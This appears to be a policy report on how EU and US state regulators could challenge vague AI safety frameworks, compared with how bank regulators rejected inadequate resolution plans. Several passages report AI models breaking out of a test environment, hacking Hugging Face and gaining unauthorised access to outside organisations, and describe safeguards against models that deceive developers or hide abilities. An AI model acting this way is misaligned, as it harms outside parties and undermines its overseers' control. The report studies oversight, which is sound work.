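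An assessment can fall due early if there are doubts about a framework, and incidents in July 2026 could plausibly have raised such doubts at two signatories. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Either company would struggle to claim it had no reason to re-examine the parts of its framework on cyberattacks and loss of control.

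The Office could use Article 91 to request these self-assessments, along with the internal rules, test results and meeting notes that show how a company applies its framework. It could also ask questions that are hard to answer in general terms, such as which past models the company would have classed as giving "significant help", or what result would have stopped the latest release. The company could be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so it would have to be careful about claiming a firm limit that its staff had never used.

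The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two other ways the Office can get information, a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a separate channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. An employee could report that a team chose its limit of 50% only after seeing a result of 35%. A business building on the model is less likely to know this, but it could formally complain that the developer had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

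### What the Office has done so far

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In these dialogues, the Office asks a company about its practices and encourages it to improve them. The Office has held them since 2025, before it could compel anyone to answer, and may use its formal powers where they aren't sufficient. Vague wording suits these dialogues because a company can often fix it by adding a paragraph.

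The Office also meets signatories in a taskforce. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which set out what a developer may do when competitors deploy potentially unsafe systems. An invented example is "We may release a model that exceeds our 40% limit if a competitor has already released a similar model without comparable safeguards." A clause like this could undo passage C entirely. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

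According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August. The article describes strict requirements for evidence and procedure, but says the Office hasn't presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. Even so, without accusing any company, the Office has made it known that it objects to a broad exception.

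The European Commission published more detailed guidance on 28 October 2026, in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The guidance interprets Commitment 8, on who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, using the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, on how they divide that responsibility. An official could use the checklist to show what is missing from a framework's description of that division.

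The report's legal method would also help in disputes about risk tiers. It applies *effet utile*, the EU law principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. If "significant help" counted as "measurable", the word "measurable" would have almost no effect. However, the Commission doesn't seem to have published a similar checklist for risk tiers, where companies have the most room to be vague.

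### The first information requests

The Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

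The Office asked two sets of questions. One went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks, and concerned copyright and those summaries. The other went to selected developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital, which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, it asked about:

- protection against theft of a model, whether by people or by other AI systems
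- the physical security of the infrastructure
- access for outside evaluators, and what the developer did about their recommendations
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

All of these concern what companies do. No published account mentions a question about whether risk tiers are measurable or how a company justified them. A company could fully answer questions about locked server rooms and outside testers even if its framework contained passage B. But answers to the question about evaluators' recommendations might reveal vague tiers if an evaluator had criticised them.

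The Office titled the document "Simple request for information", and its legal force isn't entirely clear. Mondaq says companies needn't answer a simple request about an AI system, though they can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. It also says they can be fined for ignoring requests about general-purpose models, and mentions no exception for simple ones. A developer that treated the Office's request as optional would therefore have taken a considerable risk.

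The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Virkkunen said it hadn't questioned every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some, so a company that received no request might still be under scrutiny.

By early December 2026, the Commission didn't appear to have published a finding that any signatory's framework was inadequate, though it may still have been dissatisfied with some. The Office had held its formal powers for only four months, and it prefers to talk to companies privately. If it persuaded one to rewrite a tier, the public might never find out, because the company might not have to publish even a summary of the new version. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a rough guide to timing. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, but none of its early cases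 led to a fine in the first year.

### How a case against passage B might proceed

Suppose a signatory adopts passage B, finds that 35% of novices succeed in its trial, and decides that this isn't significant help. An official might notice the missing measure before the release, but the signatory doesn't need the Office's approval and could release the model while the two discussed it.

The Office would then have the 35% result from the Model Report. The official could ask why a model that more than triples the success rate doesn't count as "significant", which is a much better question than what the word means, and the company would have to explain.

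Most cases would probably end in the dialogue that followed. The company could define the tier as a success rate of 50%, add that wording to its framework and record the change in its changelog. That would make the tier measurable, but the Office might object that the company had set the limit just high enough for its own model to stay below it. The company would have to justify the number, and the argument would shift from vagueness to acceptable risk.

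If the company refused to define the tier, the Office could request its internal rules and trial data under Article 91. If the reply was insufficient, the Office could evaluate the model under Article 92. Experts might repeat the trial with the model's refusals switched off and find that 60% of novices succeeded. The Office could then argue that the company had failed to mitigate a serious risk, and the Commission could request safeguards or restrict the model. The company might offer a clearer framework as one of its commitments to end the case.

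But the experts might instead find that hardly any novices could complete the remaining steps of making the pathogen. That would largely remove the concern about the model, and the Office's remaining objection would be that the tier is badly written. It could keep criticising the tier, and the company's poor record might lead to closer supervision. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to prove that the vague wording breached the Act, which is the weakest part of its case.

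The Office therefore has a good chance of getting passage B rewritten, mainly because most companies would rather add a paragraph than undergo an evaluation. It is much less likely to force a rewrite if the company is willing to fight and its model turns out to be fairly safe.

### Whether the Office has the people to do this

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July 2026, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the Office, according to an Associated Press report in Financial Express.

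This should be enough to read frameworks. METR counted only twelve in December 2025, so the safety unit had more than three people for each, even if all twelve companies had signed the Code. Checking whether a tier contains a measure takes an afternoon. Model Reports, incident reports and evaluations take far longer, and the same unit has to handle them for every new model. The wider Office also has new duties for AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

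Judging a framework also takes a mix of skills. Cybersecurity specialists are well placed to question a tier for cyberattacks or a plan to protect a model's weights, but they are less likely to know whether a laboratory task is a fair substitute for a step in making a pathogen. The Office can get help from the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel and from its own Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

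Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, argues that the Code gives companies too much discretion over what counts as an adequate justification, and that additional evaluators would still judge companies by the companies' own standards. Lena cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in which OpenAI counted the model's refusal of a dangerous request as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task.

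A similar choice could decide the outcome under passage C. Suppose 35 of the 100 novices succeed and another 20 fail only because the model refuses to help them. If the developer counts only the 35, it can release the model without added safeguards. If it also counts the 20 refusals as successes, the rate is 55%, which exceeds the 40% limit. An official who read only the framework wouldn't know which method the developer had used.

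Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points where developers have to make such choices, and require them to explain each choice. Officials could then compare how different companies score refusals without prescribing a single method. They would still need their own view of which explanations are good enough, and the Office hasn't yet published one for risk tiers.

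## How US states could find a framework insufficient

None of the three state laws requires an agency to approve a framework before a developer uses it. If a state considers a framework too vague, its attorney general has to sue for a fine. The attorney general can sue over the framework's content as well as the developer's failure to follow it.

| State | Who checks the text | Who can sue for a fine | Maximum fine |
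|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody in particular | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Nobody in particular, but a state office can write rules | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### California's "compliant document"

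California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four violations by large frontier developers:

- failing to publish or send in "a compliant document" that the law requires
- making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with the developer's own framework.

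The word "compliant" lets the Attorney General challenge a framework's content. A developer violates the law by publishing a framework that doesn't describe everything the law requires it to, even if the developer keeps every promise in it. New York and Illinois use the same word in their penalty sections.

The Attorney General would still have to persuade a court that the framework is insufficient. For passage A, the promise to "consider serious risks", the outcome would depend on whether the court read "approaches" narrowly or broadly. A California ruling on that word could also influence courts in Illinois, where the framework section also uses "approaches".

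The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. The section doesn't specify whether ten vague answers in one framework count as one violation or ten. In the earlier example, being specific had an expected cost of $5 million, so even a guaranteed $1 million fine would cost less. If a developer estimated a 20% chance of the maximum fine for each of ten violations, the expected cost would be $2 million, still less than $5 million. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to that, but the fine alone gives a large company little reason to write passage C.

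The penalty section also doesn't mention court orders. A developer could pay the fine and leave passage A on its website, at the risk of another suit. The Attorney General could try to get the framework rewritten under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order changes. California courts let plaintiffs base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of another statute, so publishing a non-compliant framework might qualify.

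Attorney General Rob Bonta has already used this law against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued on 16 November over the July attack in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he is seeking penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but he also wants court orders and any profits gained through the alleged misconduct.

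The suit is mainly about OpenAI's conduct. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. None of the three reports mentions a claim that OpenAI's framework was too vague. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

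Passage A would be a weak basis for a deception claim because it is close to what courts call puffery, a boast too general for anyone to rely on.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy organisations ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm, which is an objection to the substance of the companies' precautions, not just their wording. Private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property because of the practice, which would be hard if their only complaint was a vague sentence in a framework. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits based on their own Acts.

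### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One of the first complaints under SB 53 was about adherence to a framework, but it soon became a dispute over the framework's wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by not following the framework.

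The group argued that a "High" rating required misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These safeguards protect against people who misuse the model, but the complaint was about a model that might act against its developer.

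OpenAI said The Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

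If a "High" cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework by releasing the model without them. If the framework requires them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, OpenAI may have complied, but only if its proxy tests were right. The Midas Project disputed those tests too, pointing out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

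Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is the strongest criticism, because a developer that explains an unclear condition only when it releases a model can choose the reading that suits that model.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July, after the Hugging Face attack, that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project lists the GPT-5.3-Codex case under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and objects that companies write the standards by which others judge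 them.

Ambiguity helped OpenAI in at least two ways. First, a court would have to choose between the readings before finding a breach, and might hesitate to fine a company for following a plausible interpretation of its own text. Second, the ban on misleading statements about compliance exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and OpenAI could invoke this exemption if a court found its reading wrong but reasonable.

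SB 53's duty to justify material changes might not help either, because OpenAI presented its explanation as a clarification rather than a change. Critics could call it a change if it removed a safeguard that the framework had required. To resolve that dispute, a court would first have to decide what the original text meant.

However, The Midas Project could complain only because OpenAI's framework linked a named level of ability to certain safeguards. Passage A contains nothing comparable. The ambiguity might itself be a fault under SB 1047's test, which required that outsiders could easily tell whether a developer had complied. Under the enacted California law, the ambiguity alone probably doesn't make a framework non-compliant, because a framework with an unclear trigger still describes an approach.

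### New York's power to write rules

New York's Attorney General could argue that a description isn't "in detail" if nobody can tell whether it takes one condition or two to trigger the safeguards. That argument would be stronger if a rule defined "in detail".

The new office in the Department of Financial Services probably has the power to make such a rule. Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Deciding how much description satisfies the Act is a normal part of implementing it. The office could, for example, adopt the following invented rule:

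A framework describes a threshold in detail if it identifies the tests used, the result that counts as reaching the threshold, and the action that follows.

The threshold in passage C would meet this rule. The longer version of passage B, in which five biologists review a model's answers, would fail because it doesn't specify which result counts as "significant help".

A developer might challenge the rule as an attempt to restore the compliance test that New York's legislators dropped from their bill. New York's highest court held in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) that an agency may fill in the details of a statute but may not make broad policy choices that belong to the legislature. A rule about how fully developers must describe a threshold looks like a detail, but a rule that set a maximum success rate for novices would look much more like policy, because the Act leaves developers to define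 their own thresholds.

Section 1429 also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks. The office can already read the published versions online, so this requirement would help mainly if it covered unredacted copies. Officials could then see whether a redaction hid a precise test or only more general language.

Even with a rule, the office couldn't fine a developer for a vague framework, because section 1427 leaves fines to the Attorney General. The Act doesn't expressly let either the office or the Attorney General order a rewrite, but it preserves remedies under other laws. One of these laws, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business. That provision might cover a developer that kept a non-compliant framework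 online after a warning.

The office can impose penalties itself only for problems with disclosure statements and administrative charges. New York's section 1428 requires a statement of owners and contact persons much like the one in Illinois. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. The office could therefore fine a company daily for leaving out an owner, but not for publishing passage A.

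The statement has one indirect use, because the contact person it names must receive the office's inquiries. An official could ask what a company means by "significant help", but the Act sets no penalty for a vague answer that isn't false or misleading. From 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report that can include recommended changes to the Act. If developers kept publishing one-sentence descriptions, the office could ask the legislature to define "in detail" in the Act.

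### What the Illinois auditor can judge

From 2028, an Illinois auditor will have to examine each large developer's framework every year. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), proposed auditing whether a developer had complied with its own protocol.

The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which include describing ten topics in the framework and following it. The General Assembly's earlier proposal would have left the content of the protocol unexamined. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally. The statutory wording is narrower, since incident reporting and whistleblower protections are in other sections, but the difference doesn't affect the review of frameworks.

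The auditor must therefore decide whether the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic. The auditor could report passage A if that word is read broadly, but probably couldn't report passage B if it added a test for "significant help". The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a 40% limit is too high, or whether the developer's safeguards are good enough to protect the public.

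The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". A framework that omitted the security of model weights entirely would probably deviate materially. A framework with a one-sentence answer on third parties might not, especially if its other nine answers were thorough. Two competent auditors could disagree about a framework with ten thin answers.

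Illinois requires "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. Illinois doesn't use "detailed" or "in detail" for the framework itself. A developer could argue that the legislators knew how to require detail and chose not to require it for the framework.

Auditors have much better access than the public. They may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require them to work on its premises. Under passage C, an auditor could compare the published 40% limit with the trial records and see whether the developer had counted refusals as failures. Under passage B, the auditor might find a precise, unpublished internal limit, but the Act doesn't clearly require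 the developer to add it to the framework.

Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards are well established for company accounts but not for dangerous AI abilities. In a comment on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists a certified assessor ecosystem among the things that don't yet exist.

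The developer also chooses its auditor each year. It can't withhold payment because of a critical report, but the Act doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. An auditor who wants to keep a client may therefore list a complaint about vague wording under "recommendations" rather than "material deviations".

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. An adverse report doesn't force the developer to rewrite its framework, and the auditor's finding isn't in itself a violation of the Act, but the Attorney General could use a finding about the framework as evidence that it wasn't compliant. To avoid this, many developers would probably add a paragraph to the framework before the next audit, much as they might after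 a question from the EU AI Office.

Illinois also protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the Act and report it to the Attorney General. These employees could disclose that staff don't know what the developer's framework requires, which an outsider might only suspect from reading it.

### Fair notice

A developer fined for writing a vague framework could argue that the law itself is too vague to enforce. The constitutional right to due process requires laws to give fair notice of what they prohibit or require. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that courts should apply this test less strictly to economic regulation and civil penalties, partly because businesses can consult the law in advance or ask regulators to clarify it. The Court also called for a stricter test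 where a law interferes with free speech, and developers would argue that rules on the content of a published document interfere with theirs.

The objection is strongest in California and Illinois, because a short answer arguably describes how a developer "approaches" a topic. New York's law includes the words "in detail", so developers there at least have notice that a single sentence is risky.

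Officials can weaken the objection by explaining what they expect before they sue. New York's office could adopt a rule. California's Attorney General could publish guidance, which wouldn't bind a court but would make it harder for developers to claim surprise. He issued two legal advisories on AI in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An attorney general could also write to a developer, identify the vague passages in its framework and give it 60 days to improve them. The law would still be open to interpretation, but a developer that ignored the letter couldn't easily say it had no warning.

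### Compelled speech

Developers could also argue that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have given states more freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. Courts often apply a much stricter test to laws that compel other kinds of speech.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on this distinction to block parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports would probably force companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects.

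A developer could compare thresholds to those definitions, because deciding which abilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" requires judgement on a disputed subject. The state could reply that frameworks describe safety procedures for a product, much as a manufacturer might describe how it tests brakes. That reply is more convincing when a developer must state facts about its procedure, such as "An outside laboratory gives 100 people a task", than when it must explain why a 0.4% chance of a successful attack is acceptable, which is much closer to an opinion.

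A state that wanted more specific frameworks would therefore take less legal risk if it asked developers which tests they use and what they do with the results than if it asked them to defend their view of acceptable risk. The Code's requirement for justifications would be harder to copy into an American statute than its requirement for measurable tiers.

### Federal preemption

The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, is the main federal threat to the three laws, because a federal statute can override state law and an executive order alone can't. If Congress passed it, the Illinois audit might never begin, and New York might lose the power to define the phrase "in detail" by rule.

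Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI. He has also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models, so he objects to losing state rules rather than to having federal ones. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress displaces state laws before federal officials have working methods for measuring dangerous abilities, there could be a period with neither state law nor functioning federal oversight.

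Illinois already allows federal rules to replace its own. Its emergency management agency must designate federal laws or guidance that meet certain conditions, including equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. A developer that follows one counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standards. The conditions don't mention what a framework must contain, so a developer might argue that it no longer has to address the ten topics. The state could answer that the federal law must also address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Act, which should include a framework. New York's corresponding provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer that used it would still have to describe all ten topics in detail.

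## How bank regulators rejected inadequate resolution plans

State attorneys general can sue over a vague framework, but the AI laws don't expressly let them order a rewrite. Two US bank regulators can order a large bank to rewrite its plan for its own failure. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and handles failed banks, can reject the plan, tell the bank what is missing, and restrict its business until it fixes the plan.

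### What the law requires

A resolution plan, also called a living will, describes how a bank could go through bankruptcy without serious harm to the financial system. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, Lehman Brothers' failure in 2008 was more disruptive because it hadn't prepared for bankruptcy and nobody had required it to. Congress responded with section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which originally required plans from bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019) now generally sets the minimum at $250 billion, but includes the banks most important to the global financial system whatever their size.

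Under the rule that the two agencies adopted in 2011, a plan must contain:

- a strategic analysis of the plan's components
- the range of specific actions the bank proposes to take
- the bank's structure, its most important subsidiaries and how they depend on each other
- its systems for producing management information.

The agencies then judge whether the plan would work. They can reject it if it is "not credible" or "would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy, so a plan that covers every item on the list can still be rejected. The three state AI laws have no comparable test, because they require a framework to describe certain topics and the developer to follow it.

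The test is vague. The regulations define an orderly resolution as one that is completed in a reasonable time and "substantially mitigates" the risk of serious harm to US financial stability, but they don't quantify either requirement. The agencies have had to supply the detail through guidance and letters.

A rejection can lead to increasingly severe sanctions:

1. Both agencies find that the plan fails the test and notify the bank of its deficiencies.
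2. The bank submits a revised plan by a deadline and explains how it has corrected them.
3. If both agencies find the revision inadequate, or the bank misses the deadline, they may impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations.
4. If the bank still hasn't corrected the deficiencies two years after that, the agencies may order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal financial regulators.

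Wells Fargo appears to be the only bank to have reached the third step, and none has reached the fourth.

### Four years before the first joint rejection

The first group of banks filed plans in July 2012. The agencies found significant gaps and issued guidance in April 2013 on five obstacles that every plan had to address, such as foreign authorities refusing to cooperate and trading partners cancelling their contracts. Eleven banks filed again in October 2013. Some of the plans ran to tens of thousands of pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills*, but the agencies judged all eleven inadequate.

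The agencies explained what was wrong with the plans in *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (August 2014). Many plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. Banks had also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes needed for an orderly bankruptcy.

The FDIC found all eleven plans not credible. The Federal Reserve told the banks to improve immediately but didn't make the same finding, so the sanctions process couldn't begin. According to American Banker's *Regulators rebuke living wills of three more banks*, this gave the banks another year to comply. But the agencies warned that they expected to use their powers if the plans due in July 2015 didn't address the faults.

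In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC carried out that threat against five of the eight largest US banks, according to their *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). They classed a weakness as a deficiency if both agencies believed it could undermine the plan's feasibility, and as a shortcoming if it raised questions about feasibility but at least one agency didn't consider it a deficiency.

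| Bank | FDIC | Federal Reserve | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Rejected the plan | Rejected the plan | Correct deficiencies by 1 October 2016 |
| Goldman Sachs | Rejected the plan | Didn't reject it | Correct shortcomings by July 2017 |
| Morgan Stanley | Didn't reject the plan | Rejected it | Correct shortcomings by July 2017 |
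| Citigroup | Didn't reject the plan | Didn't reject it | Correct shortcomings by July 2017 |

In December 2016, the agencies announced that four of the five rejected banks had corrected their deficiencies on the first attempt (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). The fifth, Wells Fargo, had fixed its governance but not its plans for simplifying its legal structure or maintaining services shared by several subsidiaries, according to ABA Banking Journal (2016).

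The agencies prohibited Wells Fargo from starting new international banking businesses or buying nonbank subsidiaries, such as wealth advisory firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feds slap restrictions on Wells Fargo after finding bank unprepared* (2016). The agencies would also have capped the bank's nonbank and brokerage assets at their 30 September 2016 level if it hadn't corrected its plan by 31 March 2017, according to KSL's *Feds slap curbs on Wells Fargo, find 'living will' lacking*. Wells Fargo revised the plan again, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017, according to *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

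### How the agencies told JPMorgan that its plan was too vague

In an April letter to JPMorgan's chief executive, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) identified four deficiencies in the bank's resolution plan. One concerned the board's "playbooks", the instructions directors would follow as the bank approached failure.

The agencies first found that the playbooks "lack detail regarding specific triggers", how information would reach the board, and what the directors would then have to do. JPMorgan had listed many actions but hadn't linked them to any particular trigger.

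The regulators explained that JPMorgan's strategy depended on the parent company sending money to its subsidiaries before filing for bankruptcy. Without instructions on when to act, the directors might act too late, and the subsidiaries could run out of money.

The agencies required JPMorgan to amend the playbooks, or submit a project plan for amending them, so that clearly identified triggers led to specific actions. At a minimum, JPMorgan had to base the triggers on measures of capital, liquidity and market conditions, and take account of its forecasts of how much money it would need after filing for bankruptcy.

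They treated other parts of the plan in a similar way.

| What JPMorgan had written | Why it was inadequate | What the agencies required |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cash flows for only the first seven and last four days before bankruptcy, and the first three days after it | Too little support for its estimate of how much cash its subsidiaries would need | Each important subsidiary's peak daily need throughout the period of stabilisation |
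| Businesses it could sell, with general remarks about buyers | The remarks "could be applied to any business line" | Potential buyers, obstacles and a detailed project plan for each sale |
| Criteria for simplifying its legal structure | They left the bank wide discretion to allow more complexity | Clear criteria that would lead to action, and procedures for applying them |

The triggers are the bank's version of an if-then commitment, and JPMorgan had written only the "then" half. Passage B has both halves, but its "if", that a model gives "significant help" to novices, is too vague to trigger anything reliably. An AI regulator could reject it in much the same form:

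"You promise appropriate safeguards if a model gives significant help to novices. You don't link this to a test result, so we can't tell whether you would add safeguards before releasing a dangerous model. By 1 October, you must identify the test, the result that triggers safeguards, and the safeguards that follow."

The regulator could send this invented letter without knowing whether the right limit is 30% or 40%. The bank agencies likewise let JPMorgan choose the levels of its triggers, and they let Bank of New York Mellon either fix its strategy or present another. They were stricter on some technical points. For example, JPMorgan's model for positioning cash had to cover at least 30 days, and its estimates for winding down derivatives had to cover between 12 and 18 months.

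The agencies also had firmer grounds for their criticism than the words "not credible". They had told JPMorgan in 2014 which faults to correct and had directed it in 2015 to identify triggers, so the bank would have struggled to claim that it had not been told what they expected.

### Split findings since the 2019 rule

The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required* (2019) revised the agencies' regulations and added the definitions of deficiency and shortcoming to the rule. The largest banks now file every two years, sometimes submitting a shorter "targeted" plan.

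The agencies have since used the milder grade. In *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022), they reported one shortcoming among the eight largest banks, in Citigroup's 2021 plan. It concerned the quality and management of the bank's data. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) reports that in June 2024 they found weaknesses in the 2023 plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. All four concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

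The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, while the Federal Reserve considered it only a shortcoming. When the agencies disagree, the milder grade applies (regreport.info, *'Shortcomings' — and a 'deficiency'*, 2024). Citigroup's earlier shortcoming was also still outstanding three years after it filed the plan in question.

The FDIC's board was divided. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, Hill (2024) explained that he voted against finding a deficiency because the data problems were longstanding, other enforcement actions already covered them, and the bank was several years into fixing them. His argument is reasonable if the aim is to fix the data, since another sanction might add little. But it also means that a bank with a serious fault in its plan can avoid the consequences because other enforcement actions already cover that fault.

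In May 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the 2025 resolution plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign banks. They also considered all four derivatives weaknesses resolved (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026).

Either better plans or more lenient reviewers could explain this result. Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* notes that the agencies had found at least one shortcoming among the largest banks in every earlier round. The 2026 letters also gave much less direction about what the next full plans, due in 2027, should contain, and the agencies had fewer supervisory staff and resources. But the article also describes real improvements, such as exercises in which banks showed they could speed up asset sales and draw on backup funding.

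### What made the plans better

The order of events gives some evidence about which parts of the regime worked, though several often changed at once.

| Stage | What the agencies added | What the banks then produced |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | List of contents | Plans with significant gaps |
| 2013 | General guidance on five obstacles | Better narratives, but none of the eleven plans was adequate |
| 2015 | Individual letters and a warning of sanctions | Some structural changes; both agencies rejected five of eight plans |
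| October 2016 | Published letters, specific corrections and a deadline | Four of the five rejected banks corrected their plans |
| March 2017 | Restrictions on Wells Fargo | The fifth bank corrected its plan |

The list of contents by itself led to very long plans that were clearly inadequate, which suggests that New York's words "in detail" may not be enough. General guidance helped, as the agencies acknowledged in 2014, but mainly with the narratives.

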